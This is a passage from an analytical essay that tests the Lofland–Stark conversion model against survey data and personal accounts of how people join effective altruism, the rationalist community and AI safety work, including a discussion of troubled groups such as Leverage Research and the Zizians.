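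All these comparisons measured people after they had joined, so members may have learned to value cost-effectiveness by discussing it within the movement. The New York survey avoids this problem, since few of its students knew what EA was. Students who cared more about effectiveness agreed more with EA's ideas. But when students chose between policies, such as saving 1,000 lives for certain or having an even chance of saving 10,000, their choices were not associated with agreement with EA or with any of their views on existential risk. People may therefore learn to favor this kind of calculation after they join.

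### People who were already looking

The 2024 EA Survey asked respondents where they had first heard of EA and coded 1,196 of the written answers by whether EA outreach was responsible. Active outreach, such as an advertisement, a student group or a talk by a prominent member, accounted for 31.2 per cent. Another 24 per cent involved passive outreach, in which someone came across material that effective altruists had made but were not promoting to them directly, for example by searching for "effective careers" and finding an EA site. The remaining 44.8 per cent involved neither, and included people who heard of EA from a friend or read about it in a newspaper.

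The coding behind the 24 per cent records how the message reached people, not what they wanted when it arrived, so the figure should not be read as the share of seekers. Judged by motive, someone who picked up a philosopher's book out of idle curiosity belongs in the passive category, and a student who had agonised over her career for a year before noticing an EA poster belongs in the active one. The last category is just as mixed. *A taxonomy of EA origin stories*, based on an earlier survey, separates people whose friends persuaded them from people who already agreed with the ideas and only learned the name from a friend.

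The clearest seekers in the 2024 data are people who found the careers organisation 80,000 Hours themselves, though even they may have wanted only a job. 80,000 Hours introduced 15.8 per cent of respondents to EA, and one of the survey's researchers estimated that about half of its recruits found it themselves. That is roughly 8 per cent of all respondents, or closer to 6 per cent if we exclude people whom 80,000 Hours sent to the survey.

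In a 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on the long-term future, collected fuller accounts from 217 people who were doing such work or might do it. Only four described finding 80,000 Hours through a web search about impactful careers. Thirteen had come across two parts of the movement separately, such as LessWrong and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and learned later that they were connected. These thirteen seem to have been searching. Both numbers are minimums, because Open Philanthropy did not ask about either experience and many respondents did not explain how they had found 80,000 Hours.

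Some people were looking for a cause before they met EA, but the surveys show clear signs of this in only a small minority, as Greil and Rudy's comparison would predict for a respectable group. Seeking may matter even less for newcomers to AI safety now. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, people are often first introduced to the subject by podcasts, videos or the scenario *AI 2027*. These reach large audiences, and many of those people were probably not looking for a cause.

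### Age and timing

Effective altruists tend to join young, as Miss Lee's converts did. Among the 2,078 respondents to the 2024 survey, the median age at first getting involved was 24 and the average was 26.7. Open Philanthropy asked when people first heard of EA or related ideas, which usually happens earlier, and found a median age of 20. Twenty-seven per cent of those who answered were 18 or younger at the time.

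These ages fit the turning-point condition only loosely. A typical student of 20 is halfway through a degree and has no major decision due for another year. By 24, many people are in a first or second job. Neither survey recorded what else was happening in respondents' lives at the time. The movement also recruits heavily at universities, which might be enough to explain why its members are young.

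The average age at first involvement rose from about 25 in older cohorts to about 28 in recent ones. By 2024, about 57 per cent of respondents worked full time and 23 per cent were students. If turning points matter, more of them must now come from working life. In *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* (2025), Jim describes a late-career move to MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. He became interested through conversations with his son and started as operations director on 3 June 2025.

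AI now causes some of these interruptions. *Pulling the Fire Alarm* (2026) describes a software engineer who had first considered sounding a personal alarm about AI more than three years earlier, but felt ready to do so only after an employer said to stop writing code by hand. It lists recent AI achievements as a further reason. The case fits the idea that a turning point activates an existing disposition. But the change at work was also evidence that AI was advancing quickly, so it could have moved the engineer by disrupting a career, by strengthening an argument, or both. Lofland and Stark did not have to separate these effects, because Merwin's bankruptcy was not evidence about whether the Lord of the Second Advent had come.

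### Three accounts of joining

Published stories give the sequence of events that surveys leave out, but their writers may reconstruct the past in hindsight, a problem McKinnon considers more acute in conversion than in ordinary life. It helps to separate what a diary or an employer could confirm from what only the writer can report.

*An interview with someone who left Effective Altruism* (2024), published on the blog mathbabe, describes how the interviewee joined. At 16 or 17 they took a first philosophy class and read Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, which argues that people in rich countries have a duty to give much more to the poor. Then they "forgot about it". At the University of St Andrews, a friend from the same halls of residence pressed them to come to an effective altruism meeting. The group's mentorship scheme paired them with another student for a summer of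 reading and phone calls, and the two became good friends. He later rang to suggest founding a chapter of One for the World, which asks students to pledge at least 1 per cent of their future income to effective charities. The two founded it in the interviewee's final year, and the organisation hired the interviewee a couple of months after graduation.

The interviewee's account combines events that have dates (the class, the meeting, the chapter and the job) with recollected feelings, such as loving the philosophy class, being "totally diehard" about the club, and believing strongly that graduates had an obligation to give. Retrospective reconstruction can affect the accounts of leavers as much as those of converts. The interviewee has since left and calls themselves, as a philosophy student, "a usual target for that kind of thing", which is how a disillusioned person might describe what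 once felt like a free choice.

Only one of the four conditions, the outlook, is plainly present. The interviewee liked logic and moral argument, but describes no unhappiness before joining, and forgot an essay for a year or more, which a seeker would be unlikely to do. Graduation was a turning point, but it came after they had joined, so it can help explain the job but not the first meeting. None of this involved AI. The interviewee joined EA to fight poverty and admits to knowing little about AI safety.

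In *AI chased me from academia* (2026), a physicist named Mike describes far more distress. After the release of ChatGPT, he read a Twitter thread about Sydney, the erratic chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, and became convinced that AI would overtake human intelligence. He snapped at people, cried over a television comedy and saw a therapist, who told him to limit his worrying to one hour a day. He called a friend at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, and the friend gave him a reading list. He visited ARC for a week in 2023 but then took a post at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, a dream job for a theoretical physicist. He visited ARC twice more in 2025, and that December he told his colleague Juan Maldacena that he was leaving to work at ARC full time.

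Mike's distress is better attested than most, because appointments with a therapist leave a record. But it followed his change of mind about AI, which reverses the order in the Lofland–Stark model. His new belief caused the tension, and work on AI safety became a way to respond to it. He recalls an older conflict between wanting to be useful and wanting to study beautiful abstractions, and he had changed research direction several times before 2023 to produce more valuable work. That resembles the translated version of tension, and perhaps a mild kind of seeking. The changes of direction could be checked, but not the motive he gives for them. His career had not failed or ended, since he was offered the best job of his life and gave it up. The essay openly encourages readers to apply to ARC, so it has a recruiting purpose, like the Buddhist newspaper testimonies.

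*why I decided to work on AI safety* describes how its writer left a job in 2023 to work on AI safety full time. The writer connects the decision to their father's accident, which they blame on neglect and poor planning, and argues that AI might do harm in the same way. The accident and the resignation were specific events, but the link between them is an interpretation that the writer could have made before resigning or while drafting the essay.

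### People who heard and passed on

Each of these writers went on to work for the cause, so their accounts are subject to survivorship bias. Nonlinear, which gathered the career paths of AI safety researchers, warned readers about the same problem. To know whether the interviewee's love of philosophy mattered, a researcher would need to hear from the other pupils who read Singer's essay in that class and did nothing about it.

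People who look into AI risk and remain unconvinced rarely write essays about it, though a few do. In *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, a mathematics graduate describes reading two of the best-known books on AI risk and taking an introductory course, but still not understanding why people thought the subject was important. The writer was willing to consider the arguments, and perhaps to believe them, and even noticed a fear of concluding that the risk did not matter.

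*A Q1 update and 2018 in review* (Bullock and Low, 2019) describes a school project in Vancouver whose workshops on EA's core ideas reached 2,580 participants, mostly high-school students, in 2018. Teachers were enthusiastic, and surveys before and after the workshops showed small shifts towards EA's values. The project then sent 508 invitations to an advanced workshop, but only 17 students expressed interest and five came. Bullock and Low suspected that email was a poor way to reach teenagers and that many were too busy, so the other 503 had not necessarily rejected the ideas. The project tried to survey 388 students three months later, but only 37 started the survey. It did not establish how the five differed from the rest.

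McCurdy and Woodside tested whether recruiters at Yale could recognise future members. Their EA group interviewed applicants for its introductory fellowship, scored them on six qualities and later ranked those it had admitted by how involved they became. Across four cohorts, the correlation between the ranking by interview score and the ranking by involvement ran from −0.23 to 0.10, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 none. Some people who were barely admitted became extremely engaged.

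Commenters objected that the group had compared only the applicants it accepted. One likened this to looking for the effect of height among professional basketball players, who are nearly all tall. McCurdy and Woodside replied that they had turned away few applicants in some terms, which weakens the objection for those terms. A larger problem is that they ranked at most 17 people at a time, too few to detect a moderate correlation. Their result is a reason to doubt claims to know what type of person joins, but it doesn't show that there is no such type.

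A proper test would resemble the study by Hui and colleagues, who measured Chinese participants before any of them became Christians. Researchers would survey an entire year group of students before they encountered EA or AI safety, asking about discontent, outlook, searching, and recent events and their dates. They would then follow the students for several years, recording belief, belonging and commitment separately. Such data could refute the funnel logic's prediction that losing a job or graduating makes joining more likely among people who were already searching but makes little difference to everyone else.

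None of the projects in New York, Vancouver or New Haven collected these measurements and then followed everyone. One obstacle is the number of people needed. If one student in a hundred carries on, as in Vancouver, a study would have to start with ten thousand students to end with a hundred joiners. Starting with applicants to an introductory course would be much cheaper, but it would miss most people with no interest in the subject.

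## How friends, groups and reading bring people in

Lofland and Stark thought that final conversion meant "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". If that holds for AI risk communities, most members should be able to name friends who drew them in, and the most committed members should be the most likely to name some. Reading alone should seldom lead to more than interest. Members' opinions should also drift towards those of the people around them.

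Most of the evidence again comes from surveys of effective altruists. Since 2014, researchers have asked them where they first heard of the movement and what helped them get involved. The answers are only a partial guide to how people come to believe in AI extinction risk or to work on reducing it, because respondents who joined to pay for malaria nets are counted together with those who joined out of fear of extinction.

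### First contact and getting involved

In the 2024 EA Survey, respondents had most often first heard of EA from a personal contact (17.9 per cent), followed by 80,000 Hours (15.8 per cent) and books, articles and blog posts (12.7 per cent). The share for personal contact is far lower than the 82 per cent of Nichiren Shoshu converts whom friends or relatives had recruited, and it includes contacts who were not friends. Of the 201 people who described their contact, 35.3 per cent said it was a friend and 16.9 per cent a partner or other family member. Another 12.9 per cent gave a person's name, usually that of someone well known in the movement, who may only have been a speaker they once met.

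But hearing of a movement is a much smaller step than joining it. The survey also asked which factors had been important for getting involved, which is closer to what Snow and Phillips measured. Respondents could tick any number of factors, and 45 per cent ticked personal contact with effective altruists, compared with 59.2 per cent for 80,000 Hours and 34.2 per cent for GiveWell. Since fewer than 18 per cent had first heard of EA through a personal contact, at least three in five of those who ticked it must have found the movement some other way and met members afterwards.

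The routes into the movement have changed a great deal in ten years. In 2014, LessWrong was the most common place for people to first hear of it, at 39.1 per cent, but its share had fallen below 10 per cent by 2024. Hurford, Reese and colleagues, in *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, gave a lower 2014 figure of 31.4 per cent, or 255 of 813 people. The higher figure matches the same 255 people as a share of the 653 who chose a source from the list. LessWrong readers were probably over-represented, because LessWrong had advertised the survey while GiveWell, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can had not. Still, 80,000 Hours found LessWrong in second place when it surveyed its own members around the same time, so LessWrong was an important source.

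80,000 Hours, by contrast, introduced between 3 and 5 per cent of respondents in 2014 and 2015 and 24.6 per cent of the newest cohort in 2024. The share who called it important for getting involved rose from about 20 per cent to 59.2 per cent. 80,000 Hours also sends many people to the survey, but excluding them lowers the last figure only to 53.2 per cent. Money may explain part of the growth. A reader commenting on Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022* pointed out that Open Philanthropy had spent at least $211 million on expanding the part of the movement concerned with the long-term future, and that 80,000 Hours had spent $2.6 million on marketing in 2022.

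The share of respondents who said personal contact was important for getting involved rose from about 30 per cent between 2014 and 2020 to 44 per cent in 2022 and 45 per cent in 2024. The share who first heard of EA through personal contact reached 22.6 per cent in 2022 and then fell. The share who cited EA groups as important for getting involved rose from about 10 per cent in 2014 to 36.8 per cent in 2022, then fell to 30.6 per cent.

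All these figures are shares of a changing total, so a falling share does not necessarily mean fewer recruits. Sleegers and Moss checked the raw numbers for GiveWell and found that it had brought in similar numbers of respondents over the years even as its share declined.

The early movement drew heavily on a website devoted to reasoning and AI, and it seems to have recruited more through text and less through acquaintances than the later movement did. In the 2014 survey, 59 per cent of effective altruists had no more than five friends in the movement. This does not refute Lofland and Stark's model, which requires only one bond, so even a few friends would be enough.

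### An odds ratio, worked through

The friendship claim predicts a difference between more and less committed members. Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that runs the EA Survey, asked respondents to rate their engagement on a five-point scale and called the top two levels "highly engaged". Of the highly engaged respondents, 60.9 per cent said personal contact had been important for getting involved, compared with 26.5 per cent of the others.

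An odds ratio is one way to measure such a gap. The odds of an answer are the number of people who gave it divided by the number who did not. Of every 1,000 highly engaged respondents, 609 ticked personal contact and 391 did not, so the odds were about 1.56. Of every 1,000 less engaged respondents, 265 ticked it and 735 did not, so the odds were about 0.36. Dividing 1.56 by 0.36 gives an odds ratio of about 4.3. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two groups ticked the answer equally often.

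Highly engaged people were 2.3 times as likely to tick the box (60.9% against 26.5%), not 4.3 times, which is the ratio of the odds. Odds allow a fairer comparison between common and rare answers. More than half of the less engaged respondents ticked 80,000 Hours, so the highly engaged could not have been even twice as likely to tick it, but a ratio of odds has no such upper limit.

| Answer | Highly engaged | Less engaged | Odds ratio |
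|---|---|---|---|
| First heard of EA from a personal contact | 19.9% | 15.6% | 1.3 |
| Personal contact was important for getting involved | 60.9% | 26.5% | 4.3 |
| An EA group was important | 40.5% | 19.0% | 2.9 |
| A book was important | 36.1% | 18.3% | 2.5 |
| 80,000 Hours was important | 62.1% | 55.8% | 1.3 |
| GiveWell was important | 30.9% | 38.2% | 0.7 |

People who first heard about EA from a friend are only slightly more engaged later on than those who heard about it from a podcast, but people who got to know members at some point are much more engaged than those who didn't. This is what one would expect if affective bonds drew people in after first exposure, as they did in Miss Lee's sect.

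The influence could also run from engagement to friendship, since people who go to conferences and work for EA organisations meet many other effective altruists. In 2019 Rethink Priorities asked respondents how many connections in the movement they could turn to. The most common answer was none, but at the highest level of engagement 60.7 per cent had more than ten, compared with 13.7 per cent one level down and under 2 per cent below that. Part of this gap comes from the scale, which gives working at an EA-aligned organisation as an example of the highest level, and it is hard to work at one without knowing anybody in the movement. The 1965 model had a similar overlap between its definitions of intensive interaction and total conversion.

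The format of the questions accounts for some of the contrast between 1.3 and 4.3. People could name only one first source, but they ticked 3.7 factors on average when asked about getting involved. People who have encountered more of the movement's books, groups and events can tick more boxes. Hurford and colleagues warned in 2014 that the two kinds of question are hard to compare.

Respondents ticked books and personal contact on the same list, so books provide a rough check on whether engaged people simply ticked more of everything. If they did, the two odds ratios should be similar, but the ratio is 2.5 for books and 4.3 for personal contact. GiveWell's ratio is below 1, so the highly engaged did not tick every item more often. The gap between 2.5 and 4.3 is better evidence for the influence of friends than the 4.3 alone.

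A reader of the 2022 results asked whether the reasoning was circular, with people counted as engaged because they went to EA Global, the movement's main conference, and then saying that it had helped. One of the researchers replied that taking part in something is different from finding it important. More effective altruists had read an EA book than had attended a local group, but more of them credited groups than books with getting them involved. The researcher added that just over 45 per cent of highly engaged respondents in 2020 had never been to EA Global.

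That is a good answer on circularity, but other explanations remain possible. Newcomers tend to be less engaged and have had less time to make friends, which would produce some of the same pattern even if friendship had no effect. A committed member whose friends are now mostly effective altruists may also overstate those friends' past influence, which would be another case of retrospective reconstruction.

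### Do members come to share the priority?

Friends might draw someone into a movement without changing their opinions, so the surveys' questions about causes are a better test of whether members accept one another's opinions. In the 2024 survey, highly engaged respondents rated AI risks higher than less engaged respondents did. Pedersen and Moss found that engagement predicted people's priorities better than age, gender, ethnicity, student status or the year they got involved.

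Moss and Schmiess had already reported for the 2020 survey that support for causes concerned with the long-term future, which include AI, rose with engagement. In 2022, 47 per cent of the highly engaged gave their highest rating only to these causes, and 13 per cent gave it only to more immediate ones. Among the less engaged, the figures were 26 and 31 per cent.

In the 2024 data, highly engaged members rated AI, animal welfare and building the movement higher than less engaged members did, and climate change and global poverty lower. An argument about AI is not a reason to care more about animal welfare. If each member had simply followed the arguments on each subject, it would be odd for all these ratings to shift together with engagement. The pattern would make sense if newcomers gradually took on the outlook of the people at the centre.

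They would also do so if people who already had that outlook were more likely to stay in the movement. Someone who puts global poverty first can give to good charities for decades without needing the community, while someone who puts AI first may take a job at an EA-aligned organisation and so move to the top of the engagement scale. The survey's statistical model controlled for when people joined but not for what they believed at the time.

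On average, respondents somewhat agreed that they had learned a lot from effective altruists with different priorities. Most of those who put the long-term future first had started with another cause, so some of that learning probably changed minds about AI, though respondents were not asked what they had learned.

People who rated AI risks highly were also more inclined to disagree that the movement should defer to mainstream experts. They could still be influenced by their friends, even if they distrust outside experts. But members of the movement don't all hold the same opinion, since some would give AI no resources at all.

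### People who work on AI safety

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has collected evidence from people much closer to AI safety. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026), one of its grantmakers reports on a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including employees of AI companies and technical and policy organisations. The researchers asked them to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers.

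University groups were named most often, by 25 per cent, followed by 80,000 Hours (20 per cent), EA conferences (12 per cent), Yudkowsky's writing (11 per cent) and the LessWrong site (4 per cent). In 2014, by contrast, local groups came last among the things that had drawn effective altruists further in, and Hurford and colleagues thought them an underwhelming route.

A university group offers readings, talks, friends and advice about jobs, so friendship alone cannot account for its 25 per cent. The published list has no entry for friends or partners, although some respondents named a partner. The list is also biased, because the funder found some respondents through organisations that bring people into the field, and it funds many of those organisations. Bergal acknowledges both problems and cautions that the answers mostly reflect what influenced people between 2020 and 2022. The essay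 is meant to persuade more people to take up recruiting and training work, so its author has a reason to emphasise successes.

Bergal also chose nine people to illustrate the kinds of influence the funder had seen, and asked them how they had come to their current work. Their stories can't be used to estimate how common each route is, but they show the order of events.

Two of the nine were worried about AI, or at least thought it important, before they knew anyone in the field. Max Nadeau decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that somebody needed to make sure it went well. He didn't know anyone was working on this until he met other Harvard students who were. Adam Kaufman had thought from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening but did not expect to see it. He joined a reading group at Harvard, made most of his close friends there, and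 became more convinced of the urgency as language models improved. He thinks being around people planning careers in AI safety "was probably necessary" for him to consider one seriously.

Both men are hard to fit into the 1965 model, which requires a bond with a believer even for verbal conversion. One could reply that they had alternated rather than converted, but using that reply too often would make the condition impossible to refute. It seems fairer to say that these two men believed first, and that friends then led them to make a career of it.

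Catherine Brewer's account is closer to the original claim. Brewer found 80,000 Hours through an internet search, joined the EA group at Oxford, and made friends there who were interested in AI safety. Brewer argued with them a lot and became interested too. When asked, Brewer guessed that having such people around sped up taking AI safety seriously by about six months. If that is right, the friends hastened a change of mind that would have happened anyway. Nobody can check this guess, but it is more modest than converts' testimonies usually are.

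*How to become an AI safety researcher*, an older set of interviews, gives a similar picture. Every researcher interviewed knew at least something of EA or the rationalist community, and most were active in one of them. Three mentioned *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of advanced AI, as particularly influential, and three mentioned writing by 80,000 Hours.

Campaigners are nearly absent from this evidence. The 2023 survey was aimed at people on professional career paths, so someone whose friend brought them to a protest against AI companies would probably not have received it. The same is true of a machine learning engineer who moved to a safety team for the work itself and had no contact with either movement.

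### Books, forums and the company of an author

The influence of reading is often hard to separate from that of friends. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, began moving towards AI safety when someone handed him *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. A survey could record this as a book or as a personal contact, and either would be correct. Gabriel Wu received a copy of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on extinction risks, when he arrived at Harvard. He then joined a group of seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss the subject.

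Books and friends bring people in differently. A book can reach a teenager in a town where nobody else has read it, and the reader can follow the whole argument at their own pace. But nobody notices if the reader stops partway through, or agrees with all of it and then takes an unrelated job. A friend can answer the particular objection that is holding someone back, as Miss Lee did for Lester over several weeks, and can mention a job opening or ask why they missed the last meeting. Disagreeing with a friend can also strain the friendship, which is one reason to be wary of agreement reached that way.

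Reading can bring people into the rationalist community. In a 2024 survey of LessWrong users, which drew 279 responses, 21.9 per cent had found the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction by Yudkowsky in which Harry applies scientific reasoning to magic. The novel had been finished for almost ten years. Another 17.3 per cent had followed a link from Scott Alexander's blog, and friends had referred 12.7 per cent. Among the 42 people who had arrived within the past year, only two came through a friend.

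Sixty-five per cent of respondents had never been to a LessWrong meetup, and 16.4 per cent went regularly. Yet 45.5 per cent considered themselves members of the LessWrong community and another 42.4 per cent "sorta" did. At least half of the respondents therefore felt they belonged, fully or partly, to a community whose meetups they had never attended. Fewer considered themselves members of the AI alignment community, with 23.8 per cent saying they were and 28.8 per cent answering "sorta". The survey was posted on a website, so it will have favoured people who like reading online. Members who see each other every day may use the site less.

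An author or a forum might serve as the affective bond in the model. The readers had enough time to form one, since half had been around the community for five years or more, and 41 per cent had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. Anyone who spends that many hours reading one writer is likely to develop a sense of the person and some trust in their judgement, a one-sided attachment that psychologists call parasocial. It could do part of what a friend does, by making a strange idea seem less strange because of who holds it and by bringing the reader back for the next essay.

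Reading alone does not provide the personal encouragement that friends and groups can. Yudkowsky does not know most of his readers and cannot coax a wavering one to a meeting. A forum comes closer, because other users reply, argue and give praise. Aaronson's case shows that writing can create a real bond at a distance, but that bond came from a personal act of support, when Alexander wrote in his defence.

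Two of Bergal's interviewees read this material for years before they acted on it. Neel Nanda, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, read Yudkowsky's novel at 14 and discovered LessWrong and EA through it. At Cambridge he still thought AI safety was "kind of weird and vague" and expected to go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours connected him with people in the field, including some he already knew but had not had the initiative to approach. After his degree he spent a year on internships, and he says talking to people there made the work seem real and possible.

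Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, had also read the novel and LessWrong in high school, but did not expect advanced AI soon until he came across the idea again through EA around 2020. He ranked his university's EA group as his top influence, *The Precipice* second and Yudkowsky's novel fourth. The group introduced him to the subject and to people whose values he shared, and he says *The Precipice* convinced him that AI was the most pressing extinction risk.

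Bergal suspects that this pattern is common, and that people who have followed AI safety online in a detached way often begin to consider changing career once they attend a programme with others at the same stage. Bergal also thinks that newcomers now more often come to AI safety without going through EA first. These newcomers may make friends in the field later, at a training course they applied to because of something they had read.

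## Outside ties and daily contact: ordinary members and high-demand groups

Newcomers on a residential training course spend weeks among committed colleagues and see less of everyone else. This brings together the last two conditions of the Lofland–Stark model, which are daily contact with members and outside ties too weak to hold a person back.

Greil and Rudy found that intensive interaction mattered in both respectable and stigmatised groups, while outside ties weakened mainly in stigmatised groups that disrupted members' ordinary lives. If AI risk communities follow this pattern, people who make AI safety their career would usually have spent a lot of time with others who had already done so. Outside ties would weaken mainly in small groups that take over their members' lives. A software engineer who keeps her job and goes to an EA dinner once a month would probably keep her old friends.

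### How much ordinary members see of one another

Most people in the broad communities seem to have too little contact with other members to have replaced their old friends with new ones. In the EA Survey, many effective altruists reported having no connections in the movement to turn to, and most of the LessWrong users surveyed had never been to a meetup. This evidence is indirect, because these answers don't show how many friends people had outside the communities.

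A local group provides far less contact than the daily access Lofland and Stark had in mind. A three-hour dinner every month adds up to 36 hours a year. People at a three-day retreat can match that total if they talk for twelve hours a day, and their contact is as close as in Miss Lee's sect, but only until the retreat ends.

Fellowships and shared offices come closer to the daily contact found in high-demand groups. A ten-week full-time fellowship involves about 400 working hours among people who care about the same problem, not counting lunches and evenings. A desk in a shared office gives similar access for as long as the person keeps it, though others there may go home to families who never think about AI. People who share a house spend the least time apart. Someone who lives in a rationalist house and works for an AI safety organisation could easily go a week without a long conversation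 with an outsider.

People can have access to members without getting encouragement from them. For example, a housemate who works on AI safety may prefer to talk about other things in the evening.

### From agreement to full-time work

Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), an investigation of troubled groups by a member of the rationalist community, also describes a shared house that went well. Benton House, the first rationalist group house, aimed to recruit talented young rationalists. One member, Mike Blume, was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined the community. When he woke up tired, he would tell himself that the entire future of the observable universe depended on him getting out of bed and learning to program. He now thinks that people who live like this eventually burn out, but at the time his mood and his ability to do things improved greatly.

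Living with other believers raised Blume's commitment, which fits the claim that daily contact turns belief into action. Yet instead of working in AI safety, he became a programmer who donates to AI safety and global health charities, which Brennan calls a common path for rationalists.

Some people who did make AI risk their job had much less contact than Blume. University groups and conferences, which ranked high among the influences in Bergal's report, don't necessarily involve daily contact with members. Mike, the physicist, visited ARC only three times before deciding to join. Neel Nanda's year of internships is a better example of intensive interaction.

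Even Nanda's case doesn't isolate the effect of daily contact, because an internship also teaches skills, provides references and lets people find out whether they like the work. Anyone who applies for a fellowship in another city is already considering the career, so a high rate of fellows going on to AI safety jobs would prove little by itself. Comparing applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one would be more informative, although it would still measure the effect of the whole fellowship and not just the daily contact. For now, the evidence linking daily contact to full-time work comes mostly from people's own accounts of what influenced them.

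### What the troubled groups had in common

Brennan interviewed ten people connected with groups on the edge of the rationalist community, and also people who knew the community's early history. The interviewees included exes, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. These personal ties probably made people more candid, but they also mean that many interviewees came from Brennan's own circle.

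Brennan estimates that the community has hosted perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. Some were apparently harmless, but three were harmful: Leverage Research, an independent research organisation; Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival; and the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists. People who had been in or near such groups described spending their days on philosophy, psychology and relations within the group. One remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip signalled an intention to let one's comrades down. The groups' projects were vague, so no outside result could show that they were failing. Most members were in a precarious position, for instance because of mental illness, past abuse or the cost of a room in the Bay Area.

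They also talked mainly to one another. When a follower objected to something the leader of Black Lotus had done, the leader would consult several others. If three thought he was wrong and a fourth agreed with him, he sent the fourth to talk to the objector, who then heard only that someone else saw nothing wrong. A friend outside the camp could have given the objector an opinion the leader had not selected.

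In the 1965 model, outside ties matter because friends and relatives can argue against joining. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many former members of troubled groups, told Brennan about seeing people come out of the same organisation with very different experiences. Van Nostrand thought one major difference was whether they felt secure enough to object or leave. A relative with a spare room can provide that security, and so make joining much safer, without ever criticising the group.

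Benton House had the daily contact, the idealism and at least one vulnerable member. Brennan thinks it turned out better because the community helped people like Blume learn real skills. When asked about daily life, people from Benton House and similar groups remembered learning to drive and getting a first programming job. Brennan makes a similar point about the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs reasoning workshops and mostly tests its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each. The comparison is persuasive, but everyone involved already knew how the groups had turned out, and people from a house that had ended badly might not have thought to mention learning to drive.

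### Leverage Research

Leverage tried to build a complete theory of psychology. Its Connection Theory was supposed to explain how a person's goals and beliefs fit together. In sessions known as debugging, researchers drew diagrams of their own minds and practised stating what they "really" believed. When the theory proved incomplete, they explored bodywork and began to think that mental processes could pass between people through subconscious signals. At first they called these processes "demons" as a metaphor, but many became convinced that the occult was a real way to manipulate the subconscious.

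The isolation of Leverage's researchers seems to have been unplanned. They lived together to save money, and socialised and dated within the group. Leverage handled their meals, transport and post, and looked after people when debugging brought on a mental health crisis. Anyone who fell out with the organisation therefore risked losing a job, a home and most of their friends at once, and some who left found themselves helpless.

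Zoe Curzi, who had worked at Leverage, published an account in 2021 describing more direct pressure. Curzi cancelled a trip to Europe after someone suggested that cancelling would show commitment. A supervisor called her wish to perform as an actor "honestly sociopathic". Leverage had no holiday policy, so no free time was definitely her own, and she often felt uncommitted for wanting to see people at weekends. Her subgroup held debugging sessions of two to six hours to find and remove "demons" that it believed rival groups had sent. The last two conditions of the model are hard to tell apart here, because a weekend spent debugging also kept members away from outside friends.

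Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, compared Curzi's experience with her own time at MIRI. In reply, a MIRI employee recalled dating someone from OpenAI without any pressure to end the relationship, and said that colleagues had welcomed him at MIRI's events. Experiences also varied within Leverage. Brennan heard that some of its research groups stayed basically normal to the end, and that those with practical goals, such as the one developing a cryptocurrency called Reserve, tended to work better. The groups kept their research secret from one another, so people in the calmer ones may not have known what was happening in Curzi's.

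The process of joining could be quite ordinary. Olli Payne moved from New York to the Bay Area in April 2018 after hearing about communities there that wanted to have a large positive impact. Payne went to EA meetups and then to parties after EA Global, including one at a Leverage apartment, and began spending time with Leverage employees. In June, Payne attended a workshop at Paradigm, Leverage's sister organisation, found its techniques "incredibly useful" and started looking for a job at Leverage. Payne got a job at Paradigm in August 2019. Four of the seven conditions are easy to recognise here: seekership, a turning point, bonds with members and increasing contact. The move also put Payne across the country from any friends in New York.

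Stigma helped to keep sceptical outsiders away from Leverage without any effort by the group. Leverage had such a poor reputation among rationalists that its researchers had to justify or apologise for their employer at parties, so they went to fewer of them. Brennan advises rationalists to stay friends with people in a group that is going wrong and not to make them defend it. This advice seems sensible if criticism drives members back to the only people who don't criticise them, though it is hard to follow for friends who are frightened by what they hear.

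### The Zizians

Outsiders named the Zizians after Ziz LaSota, whose blog attracted some members. According to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026), the members appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and artificial intelligence. The group is linked to six violent deaths, including those of two members.

As far as outsiders can tell, the Zizians had very weak ties to people outside the group. Several people told Brennan that the main sign of someone becoming a Zizian was that they vanished from the internet for a few months and then reappeared in a news story about a murder. Authorities allege that LaSota faked her death to escape charges from a 2019 protest. When police arrested LaSota, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank in February 2025, the three were living in box trucks at the end of a dirt road in Maryland.

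Their loyalty seems to have survived arrest. CBS News reported that all three told a judge in January 2026 that they did not want protection from one another. Defendants in a joint case have practical reasons to cooperate, though, and Blank's position was more complicated because his parents pressed for his release and his lawyer tried to distance him from the others. When he left jail on bail in February, the court required him to live alone, according to the Associated Press.

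The Zizians are a hard test for a model based on friendship and daily contact, because Brennan attributes the group's violence mainly to its beliefs. Members had argued for years for an unusual version of decision theory, the study of rational choice, in which people should always escalate when threatened. Brennan's best evidence is Maximilian Snyder, whom prosecutors accuse of killing a witness against other members. Before his arrest, Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog.

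But Snyder did have a personal tie to someone else in the case. Open Vallejo's *Suspects in killings of Vallejo witness, Vermont Border Patrol agent connected* (2025) found that he and Teresa Youngblut, another alleged member, had applied for a marriage licence in November 2024. The application does not show which of them accepted the ideas first, or whether either persuaded the other, but it makes Snyder a poor example of someone converted by reading alone. The 1965 model requires a bond but not coercion, so it could still fit his case even though, as Brennan could point out, an engagement is not coercive control.

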